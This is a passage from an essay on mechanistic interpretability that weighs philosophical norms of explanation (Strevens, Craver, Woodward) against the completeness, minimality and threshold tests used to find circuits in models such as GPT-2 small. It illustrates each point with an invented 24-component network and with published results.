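The argument for omitting the weak components from the link is convincing, but the argument for adding everything to the base would also justify adding irrelevant details. Bradley accepts that an explanation of Socrates' death would be better if it mentioned that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. Bradley defends this by imagining somebody who believes that a god called Dexter gives an antidote to anyone who drinks with the right hand, and who is puzzled by the death until they hear which hand Socrates used. But the detail only removes a puzzle that a false belief created, and the choice of hand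 had nothing to do with the death. Bradley concludes that anything can explain anything, given suitable background beliefs. Craver and Kaplan count only relevant details, so they don't have to accept this. By Bradley's standard, the base should include the weak components, but also the serial number of the chip that runs the network.

Bradley also shows that contrasts alone don't exclude details. "The pigeon pecked because the card was scarlet rather than maroon" fails as an explanation because maroon is also a shade of red, but replacing "maroon" with "turquoise" makes it succeed, even though it still mentions the exact shade. Similarly, we could explain the margin of at least 2 by contrasting the full list of 24 contributions with the same list without A. Excluding the weak components requires a further rule, such as Kohár and Krickel's requirement to keep only the differences that all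 the alternatives share.

### When coarse facts make fine ones irrelevant

In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), Woodward defines a condition under which an explanation can replace many fine-grained variables with a few coarse ones. The fine variables are conditionally irrelevant to an explanandum, given the coarse ones, if:

1. Some intervention on the coarse variables changes the explanandum.
2. Some intervention on the fine variables changes the explanandum.
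3. Once an experimenter has fixed the coarse variables, no further change in the fine ones that is compatible with those values changes the explanandum.

The pigeon example satisfies all three conditions. Changing the card from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but changing its shade of red makes no difference. Condition 3 is demanding because it covers every compatible change. Putnam's argument about the peg relied on the weaker claim that different arrangements of molecules can produce the same shape.

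In the exact case, the coarse variables can be A, B, C, S and the weak components' total, and the fine variables the twenty separate contributions. Given the coarse variables, the separate contributions are conditionally irrelevant, because they affect the margin only through their total. They are not conditionally irrelevant given A, B, C and S alone, because switching off one weak component lowers the margin to 3.29 even if the strong ones stay the same. Woodward's argument therefore justifies merging the weak components, but not ignoring them.

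In the coarse case, the weak components are unconditionally irrelevant if an experimenter can only switch them on or off. But setting one to −1.3 would lower the margin to 1.99. If interventions like this count, the component satisfies condition 2 and violates condition 3 when only the strong components are fixed. So interventions need some limit, such as the requirement in Craver and colleagues' revised test that they stay within an overlapping range of normal activity.

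Woodward admits that complete conditional irrelevance may be uncommon. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows it to be partial, so that some lower-level details matter and others don't. Irrelevance can also be approximate. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas. Given the gas's temperature and pressure, most facts about its molecules are nearly irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour, and the entry asks whether a completeness norm would allow a researcher to omit them. In the network, A, B, C and S determine the margin to within 0.2. Whether that is close enough depends on how much error the researcher accepts, as it did when Strevens left the other planets out of the explanation of Mars's orbit.

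Woodward concludes only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the fine one, even when someone could produce the fine one. Usually nobody can. In the mid-1950s, for example, Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand superconductivity, even though he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Woodward requires an explanation to show what the outcome depends on, so knowing that a derivation exists isn't enough. This requirement rules out most attempts to explain the stock market by fundamental physics. It has less force against detailed explanations of a neural network, because a computer can carry out the whole calculation. The case for leaving out detail there depends more on conditional irrelevance.

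### Which parts count as parts?

Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists' norms can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones because they don't determine which parts an explanation should mention. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, when it is exposed to them. A textbook explains this with membranes, channels and ions. Franklin-Hall proposes a rival model that cuts the neuron into quarters, each of which changes the state of the next. Nobody would accept this as a good explanation, but the quarters pass Craver's mutual manipulability test because changing a quarter can change what the neuron releases, and stimulating the neuron changes the state of each quarter.

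The 24-component network can also be divided into quarters, each with one strong component and five weak ones. These four blocks contribute 2.05, 1.05, 0.55 and −0.35, which add up to 3.3, and removing any of them has a clear effect. Each weak component is now part of a block, so no one has to decide whether to omit it.

She also raises what she calls the stop problem, a version of the objection that the mechanists' reasoning would require every explanation to go down to fundamental physics. The objection applies to weak components as well. If A, B and C improve on a black box by revealing some of the causes, including the weak components should improve the explanation further by revealing the rest.

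Mechanists can answer the stop problem by appealing to contrasts, as the 2020 revision of the completeness norm does, but contrasts don't help with the quarters. The block that contains A is relevant to why the margin is at least 2, because removing that block leaves a margin of 1.25.

Woodward's work suggests a better answer. He treats two variables as distinct if every combination of their values is possible, and he prefers explanations that represent distinct variables separately. An experimenter can switch off A while leaving on the five weak components in its block. A model with one variable for the whole block can't represent the result. This is a good reason to reject arbitrary blocks, but it favours more variables. Even a single variable for the total of the weak components is too coarse to show what would happen if one of them failed.

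Franklin-Hall's charge is therefore partly right for weak components. A contrast can exclude components after a researcher has listed them, but it doesn't determine the list. Strevens and the defenders of minimal models have a similar problem, because their calculations for this network also start from a given list of 24 components.

### Is generality a merit in itself?

Putnam's further reason for preferring the shape of the peg to its molecules was that more general explanations are objectively better, because scientists look for laws. Sober replies that there may also be laws about molecules, and about how molecular properties produce large-scale properties, so the search for laws doesn't favour one level. Strevens, too, counts generality as one merit among others.

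An explanation can be too general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's theory recommends explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles or feeds it, "the pigeon saw red, or someone tickled or fed it" covers every case of pecking but leaves open which of these happened this time. Blanchard replies on Woodward's behalf that a good explanation should identify which changes would have prevented the outcome, and that a moderately general explanation does this best. If his reply works, generality is valuable only as far as it helps identify those changes.

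Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia support this conclusion. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Boyle's law together apply to more systems than Boyle's law alone, but they don't explain the pressure of a gas any better. If biologists explain how a neural circuit works in one kind of animal, finding the same circuit in other kinds doesn't improve that explanation. Likewise, finding a circuit in ten more language models wouldn't make it a better explanation of the first model's behaviour.

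Jansson and Saatsi (2017), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, distinguish three ways an explanation can be general. It can apply to things made of different materials, hold under different laws of nature, or cover different values of the variables it mentions. They argue that only the third adds explanatory power. Their example is a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. Knowing only that the division is mathematically impossible seems to explain little or nothing, even though this is true whatever strawberries are made of and whatever the laws of physics are. Learning that she would succeed with 24 gives a thin explanation, and learning that she would succeed with any multiple of three gives a good one. The explanation improves while its independence from materials and laws stays the same, so the improvement must come from knowing what the outcome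 depends on.

This counts against treating the irrelevance of the weak components as part of what explains the margin. A proof that the margin stays above 2 for any contribution from the weak components within some range shows what the outcome doesn't depend on. It justifies leaving those components out, but if Jansson and Saatsi are right, the explanatory power comes from the components that remain. Batterman and Rice can reply that their question is about many systems, so an explanation that applies to only one of them is incomplete.

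### Who chooses the explanandum?

Whether an explanation should include a weak component depends more on the phenomenon we choose to explain than on the norm we apply. Franklin-Hall writes that no behaviour is "delivered to us by the world". Woodward accepts that our interests determine what we want to explain, and adds that every theory of explanation has to allow for this. Once we have chosen, however, it is an objective fact whether a given detail is conditionally irrelevant.

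Fixing the phenomenon is a good answer to the worry that explanation is merely subjective. But the researcher still has a lot of freedom in how precisely to describe the phenomenon, and can exclude almost any weak component with a coarse enough description or include it with an exact enough one. The precision of the description therefore sets the minimum effect size a component needs to be included.

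Even someone with no particular practical aim can criticise the choice. Nothing about the network makes a margin of 2 special, so a researcher who settled on that figure after seeing which components it excluded would have assumed the result. Zero is a better threshold, because the network starts to prefer the right answer there. Exactness can be just as arbitrary, because at enough decimal places the margin depends on how the hardware rounds numbers, and hardly anyone would want a circuit to include rounding.

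The problem is more serious when the phenomenon studied is narrower than the conclusion. Suppose that on a harder sentence the four strong components add up to −0.1, while the weak ones supply 0.2. The network then scores the right name higher by 0.1, and only because of the weak components. A researcher who studied only the sentence about the keys could correctly say that the weak components weren't needed there. But researchers usually propose a circuit for a whole class of sentences, and that one easy sentence doesn't justify leaving the weak components out.

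## Tests of completeness and minimality in circuit research

One of the most closely studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and covers a class of sentences like the one about the keys. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They also devised tests of circuit completeness and minimality, and later researchers kept both terms, sometimes with new definitions.

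### The name-selection circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's margin for the right name averaged 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

They then worked backwards from the output. With path patching they found the heads that directly changed the margin, then the heads that those depended on, and so on towards the input. This gave them a circuit of 26 heads, which does roughly the following:

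1. Some heads detect that a name, here "John", has already occurred.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from the repeated name.
3. A third group copies the name that still receives attention, "Mary", to the output.

The 26 also include two suppressors and eight backups. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the total as 28.)

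To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what the head outputs on every sentence of that type. The circuit's margin was 0.46 below the whole model's, which makes it 87% faithful.

Wang and colleagues left the multilayer perceptrons running throughout. Removing any one of them except the first made little difference, but removing all eleven after the first brought the average margin down to −1.1, so the model tended to prefer the wrong name. The completeness norm would therefore require an explanation to include at least some of these eleven, even though each looks dispensable alone. Wang and colleagues list the perceptrons' role among the things they don't yet understand.

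### Circuit completeness

A circuit can be faithful even though it leaves out a large part of what the network uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical subcircuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough for the behaviour. The first subcircuit alone is perfectly faithful, but the network uses both. To detect such omissions, they remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole network, and compare what is left:

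incompleteness score for K = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Here M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and K is any set of components in C. C∖K is the circuit without K, and F is the average margin. A circuit is complete if the score is small for every K. When K is empty, the score is the gap in faithfulness. In the parallel network, let C be the first subcircuit and K be all of C. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the network still performs the task with its second subcircuit, so the score is large.

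In the 24-component network, A, B and C contribute 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to the margin, each of the twenty weak components contributes 0.01, and S contributes −0.4. Removing K = {A} lowers the margin of the circuit {A, B, C} to 1.5 and the network's to 1.3, so the score is 0.2, about 6% of the original margin. Every other K gives the same score because the contributions are additive. Wang and colleagues don't say how small the score has to be for a circuit to count as complete, but many researchers would probably accept 6%.

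This circuit leaves out 21 components that are relevant to the exact margin under the completeness norm. Its score is low partly because the omissions offset each other. If each weak component supplied 0.02 instead of 0.01, together they would cancel S exactly, and {A, B, C} would score a perfect 0 for every K with the same 21 components missing. In the original network, adding S to the circuit doesn't improve the score, because the circuit's margin goes from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low. The test removes only components that the circuit includes, so it doesn't show what an omitted component does by itself. For a similar reason, it doesn't test the perceptrons of GPT-2 small, which keep running in both the circuit and the model.

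A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. The scores were small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads with the same function. When they built K one head at a time to maximize the score, the score reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire margin. The high-scoring sets mixed heads from different classes, and nobody has a clear account of what the circuit is missing in those cases.

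Even so, the test was useful for comparing the full circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the backups and suppressors. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's margin, so it was more faithful than the full circuit despite having half as many heads. But it was much less complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. When they deliberately searched for bad cases, the two circuits did about equally badly.

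The constant score of 0.2 in the invented network depends on addition, but real circuits are only partly additive. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections behind name selection in GPT-2 small into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The parallel subcircuits that Wang and colleagues imagined are a large OR gate. In GPT-2 small, the AND gates almost always combined heads with different functions. The OR gates mostly linked functions in nearby layers, while the ADDER gates spanned the longest distances and often involved perceptrons.

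### Circuit minimality

The second test is meant to detect superfluous components. The researcher removes some set K from the circuit, then removes one more component v, and measures the effect of the second removal:

minimality score for v, given K = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

A component v is scored by how much the margin changes when v is removed from a circuit once a set K of the circuit's other components, possibly empty, has been removed. The circuit is minimal if every component has a high score for at least one K. In the circuit {A, B, C}, for example, removing A leaves a margin of 1.5, and then removing C leaves 1.0. C's score when K is {A} is therefore 0.5, or 15% of the full network's margin of 3.3. A weak component added to this circuit would score 0.01, or 0.3%, for every K, so the larger circuit would not be minimal.

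All 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit scored at least 1% of the model's margin for some K. A head that detects repeated names scored highest, at about 37%, after Wang and colleagues had removed two others of the same type. Two of the backup heads scored lowest, reaching about 1% only after the heads that normally copy the name were removed. Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the circuit includes no irrelevant heads, though they acknowledge that some contribute little.

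Explanatory minimality is much stricter than this test. In the network with two parallel subcircuits, the circuit that contains both passes the test, because removing the second subcircuit makes every part of the first essential, and vice versa. Strevens's procedure would instead give two separate kernels, one for each subcircuit, because either is enough to entail the behaviour.

Circuit minimality is closer to the completeness norm than to the minimality norm, because the completeness norm counts a component as relevant if it makes a difference in some altered version of the network. Circuit completeness and circuit minimality are rough checks on the "all" and the "only", respectively, in Craver's "all and only". Neither tests whether the behaviour requires a component in the intact network, which is what Strevens wants to know.

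### Does the circuit hold up on other sentences?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections but measured its faithfulness by removing whole heads. The paper's experiments show that the score for a fixed circuit is highly sensitive to such choices. The 87% figure therefore describes the circuit under one method of ablation. The completeness and minimality scores depend on the same measurements, so they are probably sensitive to the method too.

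The choice of sentences matters too. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred twice. In a second variant, "Mary" occurred three times. A circuit that works by rejecting the repeated name should fail on both, but it did better than the model it was supposed to explain:

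| Sentences | Margin of the model | Margin of the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit alone. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repetition, and the experimenter disables all other paths. The circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so it keeps predicting "Mary". The whole model detects both repetitions, and its margin falls.

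They then searched for new circuits for the two variants. The new circuits used all the original heads and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original circuit, with extra connections from the added words. So the original circuit's heads generalised very well, but its connections did not. The original circuit omitted the missing paths because they had little effect on the original sentences, but they make a large difference when both names occur twice. A researcher who wanted to explain name selection in general would need to include them.

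### Statistical tests of six circuits

"Small" and "high" are vague, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to replace them with statistical tests. They designed three strict ones:

- Equivalence: on random inputs for the task, the circuit should do better than the whole network about half the time. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
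- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the rest of the network should perform no better on inputs where the whole network does well than on inputs where it does badly. More exactly, the two performances should be statistically independent.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should usually change its performance more than removing an irrelevant connection would.

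The third test requires irrelevant connections for comparison, but no list of them exists. Shi and colleagues therefore added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change. They did this 10,000 times for each circuit from GPT-2 small. They considered a connection in the original circuit unnecessary if the evidence showed that its effect exceeded fewer than 90% of these changes.

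They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. The discovered circuits select a name, perform induction, predict a variable name in a Python program's documentation, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a year after 1973.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
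|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Name selection | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, while the other discovered circuits came from much simpler transformers. A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a problem.

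The name-selection circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test but failed Shi and colleagues' test, partly because Wang and colleagues tested heads while Shi and colleagues tested connections, and a necessary head may have some unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues also remove one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues could first remove whatever made a head look unimportant. A backup can therefore easily pass Wang and colleagues' test and fail Shi and colleagues' test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-selection circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

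Their minimality test gives clear results in the 24-component network if we apply it to components instead of connections. Suppose the circuit is {A, B, C} plus one weak component. Removing the weak component changes the margin by 0.01. A component added at random from outside the circuit is either another weak component, which has the same effect, or S, which has an effect of 0.4. The weak component never has the larger effect, so it is unnecessary. If the circuit is {A, B, C, S} instead, S passes because its effect of 0.4 is larger than that of any component outside the circuit.

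The test therefore sets a minimum effect size by comparing a component with parts of the network outside the circuit. But it assumes that a randomly added path is irrelevant. This is false if a network depends on many weak components together, as GPT-2 small depends on its later MLP layers. The test then compares one small contributor with others like it, and none of them will stand out, even if removing them all would destroy the behaviour.

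Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, in which the circuit only had to do better than random circuits. The name-selection circuit was more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing an equally large random set. The first result is more convincing, because damage is an unreliable measure of how much of a mechanism a circuit contains. When Shi and colleagues removed connections by substituting values from another input, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. The first result supports their conclusion that the discovered circuits are far from arbitrary, though they fall short of the ideal.

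### Four notions of minimality

Removing components one at a time can miss superfluous ones, because some components may be superfluous only as a group. Better statistics can't fix this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four notions of minimality that address the problem to different degrees. All four depend on a fixed criterion that classifies each circuit as either faithful or not.

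Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It has six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output "x₁ XOR x₂", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines all six outputs with XOR, so it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two identical outputs cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The network's output is therefore always x₂, and a circuit is faithful if its output is always x₂ too.

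| Notion | What a faithful circuit must also satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component makes it unfaithful | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it unfaithful | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components makes it unfaithful | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | {v₁} |

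The whole network is quasi-minimal because it needs v₁, although v₆ does nothing. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why testing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing v₁ makes the circuit's output always 0, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ makes it x₁ XOR x₂. Each component therefore seems essential, but v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, and removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful alone.

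Of the four notions, subset-minimality is the closest to Strevens's requirement that nothing more can be removed from a kernel. He doesn't require the kernel to have the fewest possible premises, and the example suggests he is right. The network's output is x₂ because v₁ supplies it and the other five components cancel out. It is equally true that v₂ and v₄ supply it and that v₁, v₃ and v₅ cancel out. Cardinal minimality selects {v₁} only because it has fewer components.

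Hadad and colleagues also report that a simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search goes through the components once and deletes each one if what remains is still faithful. Suppressors can easily violate monotonicity. Suppose a circuit in the 24-component network counts as faithful if its margin is at least 2 with everything else set to zero. A alone is faithful, with a margin of 2.0, but adding S lowers the margin to 1.6 and makes the circuit unfaithful.

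One way to guarantee monotonicity is to require that a circuit remain faithful across a range of inputs and of values for the omitted components. The earlier calculation of Strevens's kernels used a similar approach, scoring each set of components by the lowest margin it guaranteed. Adding a component can never reduce the guaranteed margin, so faithfulness is monotonic, and the subset-minimal circuits are the two kernels, {A, B} and {A, C}.

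Hadad and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for small image-recognition networks. On a network that reads handwritten digits, an ordinary search that checked faithfulness on sample images found circuits of about 13 neurons on average, but only 19% of them stayed faithful under every slight change to the images within a set range. A search that required proof of faithfulness across that range found circuits of about 16 neurons, and all of them passed. The proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for the ordinary search, and the available tools can't yet handle large language models.

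### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

The 24 components of the invented network form about 17 million possible circuits, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³. A researcher can't try them all, but there might be a way to avoid doing so. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether such shortcuts exist for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components.

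Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a network contains a circuit that has at most a given number of neurons and reproduces the network's output on one input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but every known method that can find one in any network has a running time that grows enormously with network size, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input makes the problem harder still. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

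A quasi-minimal circuit for one input is much easier to find. The researcher puts the neurons in a fixed order and binary-searches for a point where deleting one more changes the output, which takes about eight checks for 144 components. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components, and the square of 144 is 20,736. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size when faithfulness isn't monotonic.

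Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why automated searches that delete one component at a time often return circuits with superfluous parts. Such searches are fast, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This explanation is plausible, though the proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but think the experimental evidence so far counts against it.

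The size of the smallest circuit also depends on how faithful it has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on the name-selection task. The standard model needed 4,000 connections to reach 90% faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%, so most of the extra 12,000 must individually contribute very little. The adversarially trained model needed only 1,000 and 2,000, but at 70% the standard model had the smaller circuit. These are the first circuits to reach each level in one search, so smaller ones may exist.

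## Cutoffs for weak components

Researchers can't try every possible circuit, so they measure or estimate the effects of components and connections, and add or remove them until they meet a stopping rule. That rule determines which weak components the circuit leaves out.

### One threshold for every connection

Before 2023, researchers mostly found circuits by hand, patching one part after another until they were satisfied with what was left. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). Its user chooses a threshold, τ, and the program then works backwards through the network:

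1. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and go to the output.
2. Test each connection that leads into the current component, beginning with those from the latest layers. To test a connection, replace what passes along it with its value on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with unrelated names.
3. If the circuit's predictions are now further from the whole network's by less than τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
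4. Move one component back towards the input and repeat.

The distance between predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. ACDC removes a connection from circuit H if

KL(network, H without the connection) − KL(network, H) < τ

The program tests later connections in a circuit that has already lost many others, so the order of testing can affect the result. For induction, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested the heads within a layer in ascending numerical order. Those numbers are only labels, so the improvement is hard to defend as a discovery about the mechanism.

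Circuit size depends heavily on τ. The table shows results for a small transformer that predicts a variable name in a Python program's documentation.

| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-connection circuit closely matches the one earlier researchers proposed, and Conmy and colleagues count this as a success. But both circuits have a negative margin, so on average they favour a wrong name. They may well contain the main pathway, but they don't reproduce the behaviour when run alone. The circuit with 258 connections does reproduce it, but is too large to understand easily.

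The same thing happened with name selection in GPT-2 small. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 connections. These included some between suppressors, but they also involved many heads that nobody had documented. Conmy and colleagues call these heads extraneous. By the completeness norm, some of them may be weakly relevant. Comparison with the hand-made circuit can't show whether they are, because, as Conmy and colleagues warn, such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

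ACDC resembles Strevens's eliminative procedure, but it is used to explain the network's exact predicted probabilities, which nearly every component affects at least slightly. Without some tolerance for changes in those probabilities, it would remove very little. Strevens also tolerates some inaccuracy, but he judges the accuracy of the explanatory model as a whole, while ACDC applies its cutoff to each removal separately.

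### When small effects add up

In the 24-component network, A contributes 2.0 to the margin, B 1.0, C 0.5, each of the twenty weak components 0.01, and S −0.4, for a total of 3.3. Suppose a researcher drops every component whose own effect is smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. This removes all twenty weak components, which together supply 0.2, or 6% of the margin, a loss many people would accept.

Now suppose the network has 200 weak components of the same size. The margin is 5.1, and the same cutoff removes 2.0 of it, as much as A supplies. The four remaining components account for only 61% of the margin, even though each weak component has the same effect as before. Expressing the cutoff as a share of the margin makes the problem worse, because each weak component's share falls from 0.3% to 0.2% even though their combined share rises.

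This accumulation occurred in a real network when ACDC removed 1,119 connections from the Python model at τ = 0.005. Each removal added less than 0.005 to the divergence, but the total reached 0.33, 66 times the threshold. If each removal had added just under the threshold, the total would have been about 5.6. GPT-2 small provides a more dramatic case, because its eleven later perceptrons matter little to name selection individually but a great deal together.

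A researcher can limit the total loss instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) writes ACDC's rule in a form that does this, removing a connection from H only if

KL(network, H without the connection) < τ

The original rule limits how much each removal adds to the divergence. This one limits the divergence of the whole circuit, so the final circuit stays within τ of the network however many connections the program removes.

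We can apply both rules to the 24 components, using the distance between the circuit's margin and 3.3 in place of the KL divergence, and setting τ to 0.05.

| Order of testing | Limit on each removal | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Weak components first | A, B, C | A, B, C, S and sixteen weak components |
| S first | A, B, C, S | A, B, C, S and sixteen weak components |

Under the original rule, whether S is kept depends on the order in which components are tested. If the weak components are removed first, the margin is 3.1, and removing S then raises it to 3.5, which is just as far from 3.3. Conmy and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the margin in an early version of ACDC. During a single run on name selection, the circuit's margin ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, and the outcome depended on the order of testing. This was one of their reasons for preferring the KL divergence.

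Limiting the total prevents a large hidden loss, but the resulting circuit includes sixteen of twenty identical components, and only the order of testing determines which four it omits. Both philosophical norms treat the twenty alike, so neither supports this result. A researcher could also treat them alike by listing the strong components and reporting the effect of removing all the others at once.

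### Scoring every circuit size

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoid choosing a threshold. They want to compare methods for finding circuits, and a method shouldn't win because its user happened to pick a good cutoff. So they have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and measure the faithfulness of each:

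faithfulness = (circuit's margin − margin with everything ablated) ÷ (network's margin − margin with everything ablated)

A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that its margin equals the network's. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives a curve, which Mueller and colleagues summarise in two ways:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outdo the network.
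- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Lower is better, so it rewards circuits that behave like the network, including its weaknesses.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both goals, sometimes in the same study. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour.

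The two goals lead to different rankings of the 24 components. One ranks them by how much they raise the margin, which puts S last. The other ranks them by the size of their effect on the margin, ignoring its sign, which puts S fourth. The scores below use every circuit size from zero to 24 components, with omitted components set to zero.

| Ranking | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
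|---|---|---|
| By contribution, S last | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| By size of effect, S fourth | 0.93 | 0.07 |

CPR favours leaving S out for as long as possible, much as Strevens's kernels for a margin of at least 2 leave it out altogether. CMD favours including it early, which is closer to the completeness norm. (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding suppressors. That doesn't happen here, but it would if the largest effects in the network were negative.)

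A curve also reflects weak effects that add up. With 200 weak components instead of 20, the CMD of the ranking by size rises from 0.07 to 0.20, because small circuits fall well short of the network's margin. This is an advantage over a cutoff on single effects, but the curve doesn't determine which of its circuits a researcher should offer as the explanation.

The benchmark's results are also relevant to whether single effects are a good guide. The table gives CMD scores for name selection in GPT-2 small and in Qwen-2.5, a newer model with about four times as many parameters.

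| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate effects from gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learn which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG uses gradients, which show how the margin would respond to tiny changes, to estimate the effect of every connection in a few runs. Surprisingly, exact measurements did far worse than these estimates on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and the effects of removing connections individually may not predict the effect of removing many together. But EAP-IG also scores connections individually, and it did very well on the same model. The shortage of examples thus seems the more likely explanation for this gap, although the general warning about joint effects is sound.

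CMD gives little weight to circuits small enough for people to read. Circuits with at least 50% of the connections account for half the area, while those with less than 1% can add at most 0.01 to the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% and everything from 2% onwards would score about 0.015, better than most entries in the table. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the connections that Conmy and colleagues counted is still more than 300.

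This may help to explain why EAP-IG's results differ so much between two studies. EAP-IG had the best overall results in the benchmark, which didn't include ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two methods at the circuit sizes that ACDC produced, in models with more than 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the original accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a method can have an excellent score for the whole curve and still fail at the size a researcher needs.

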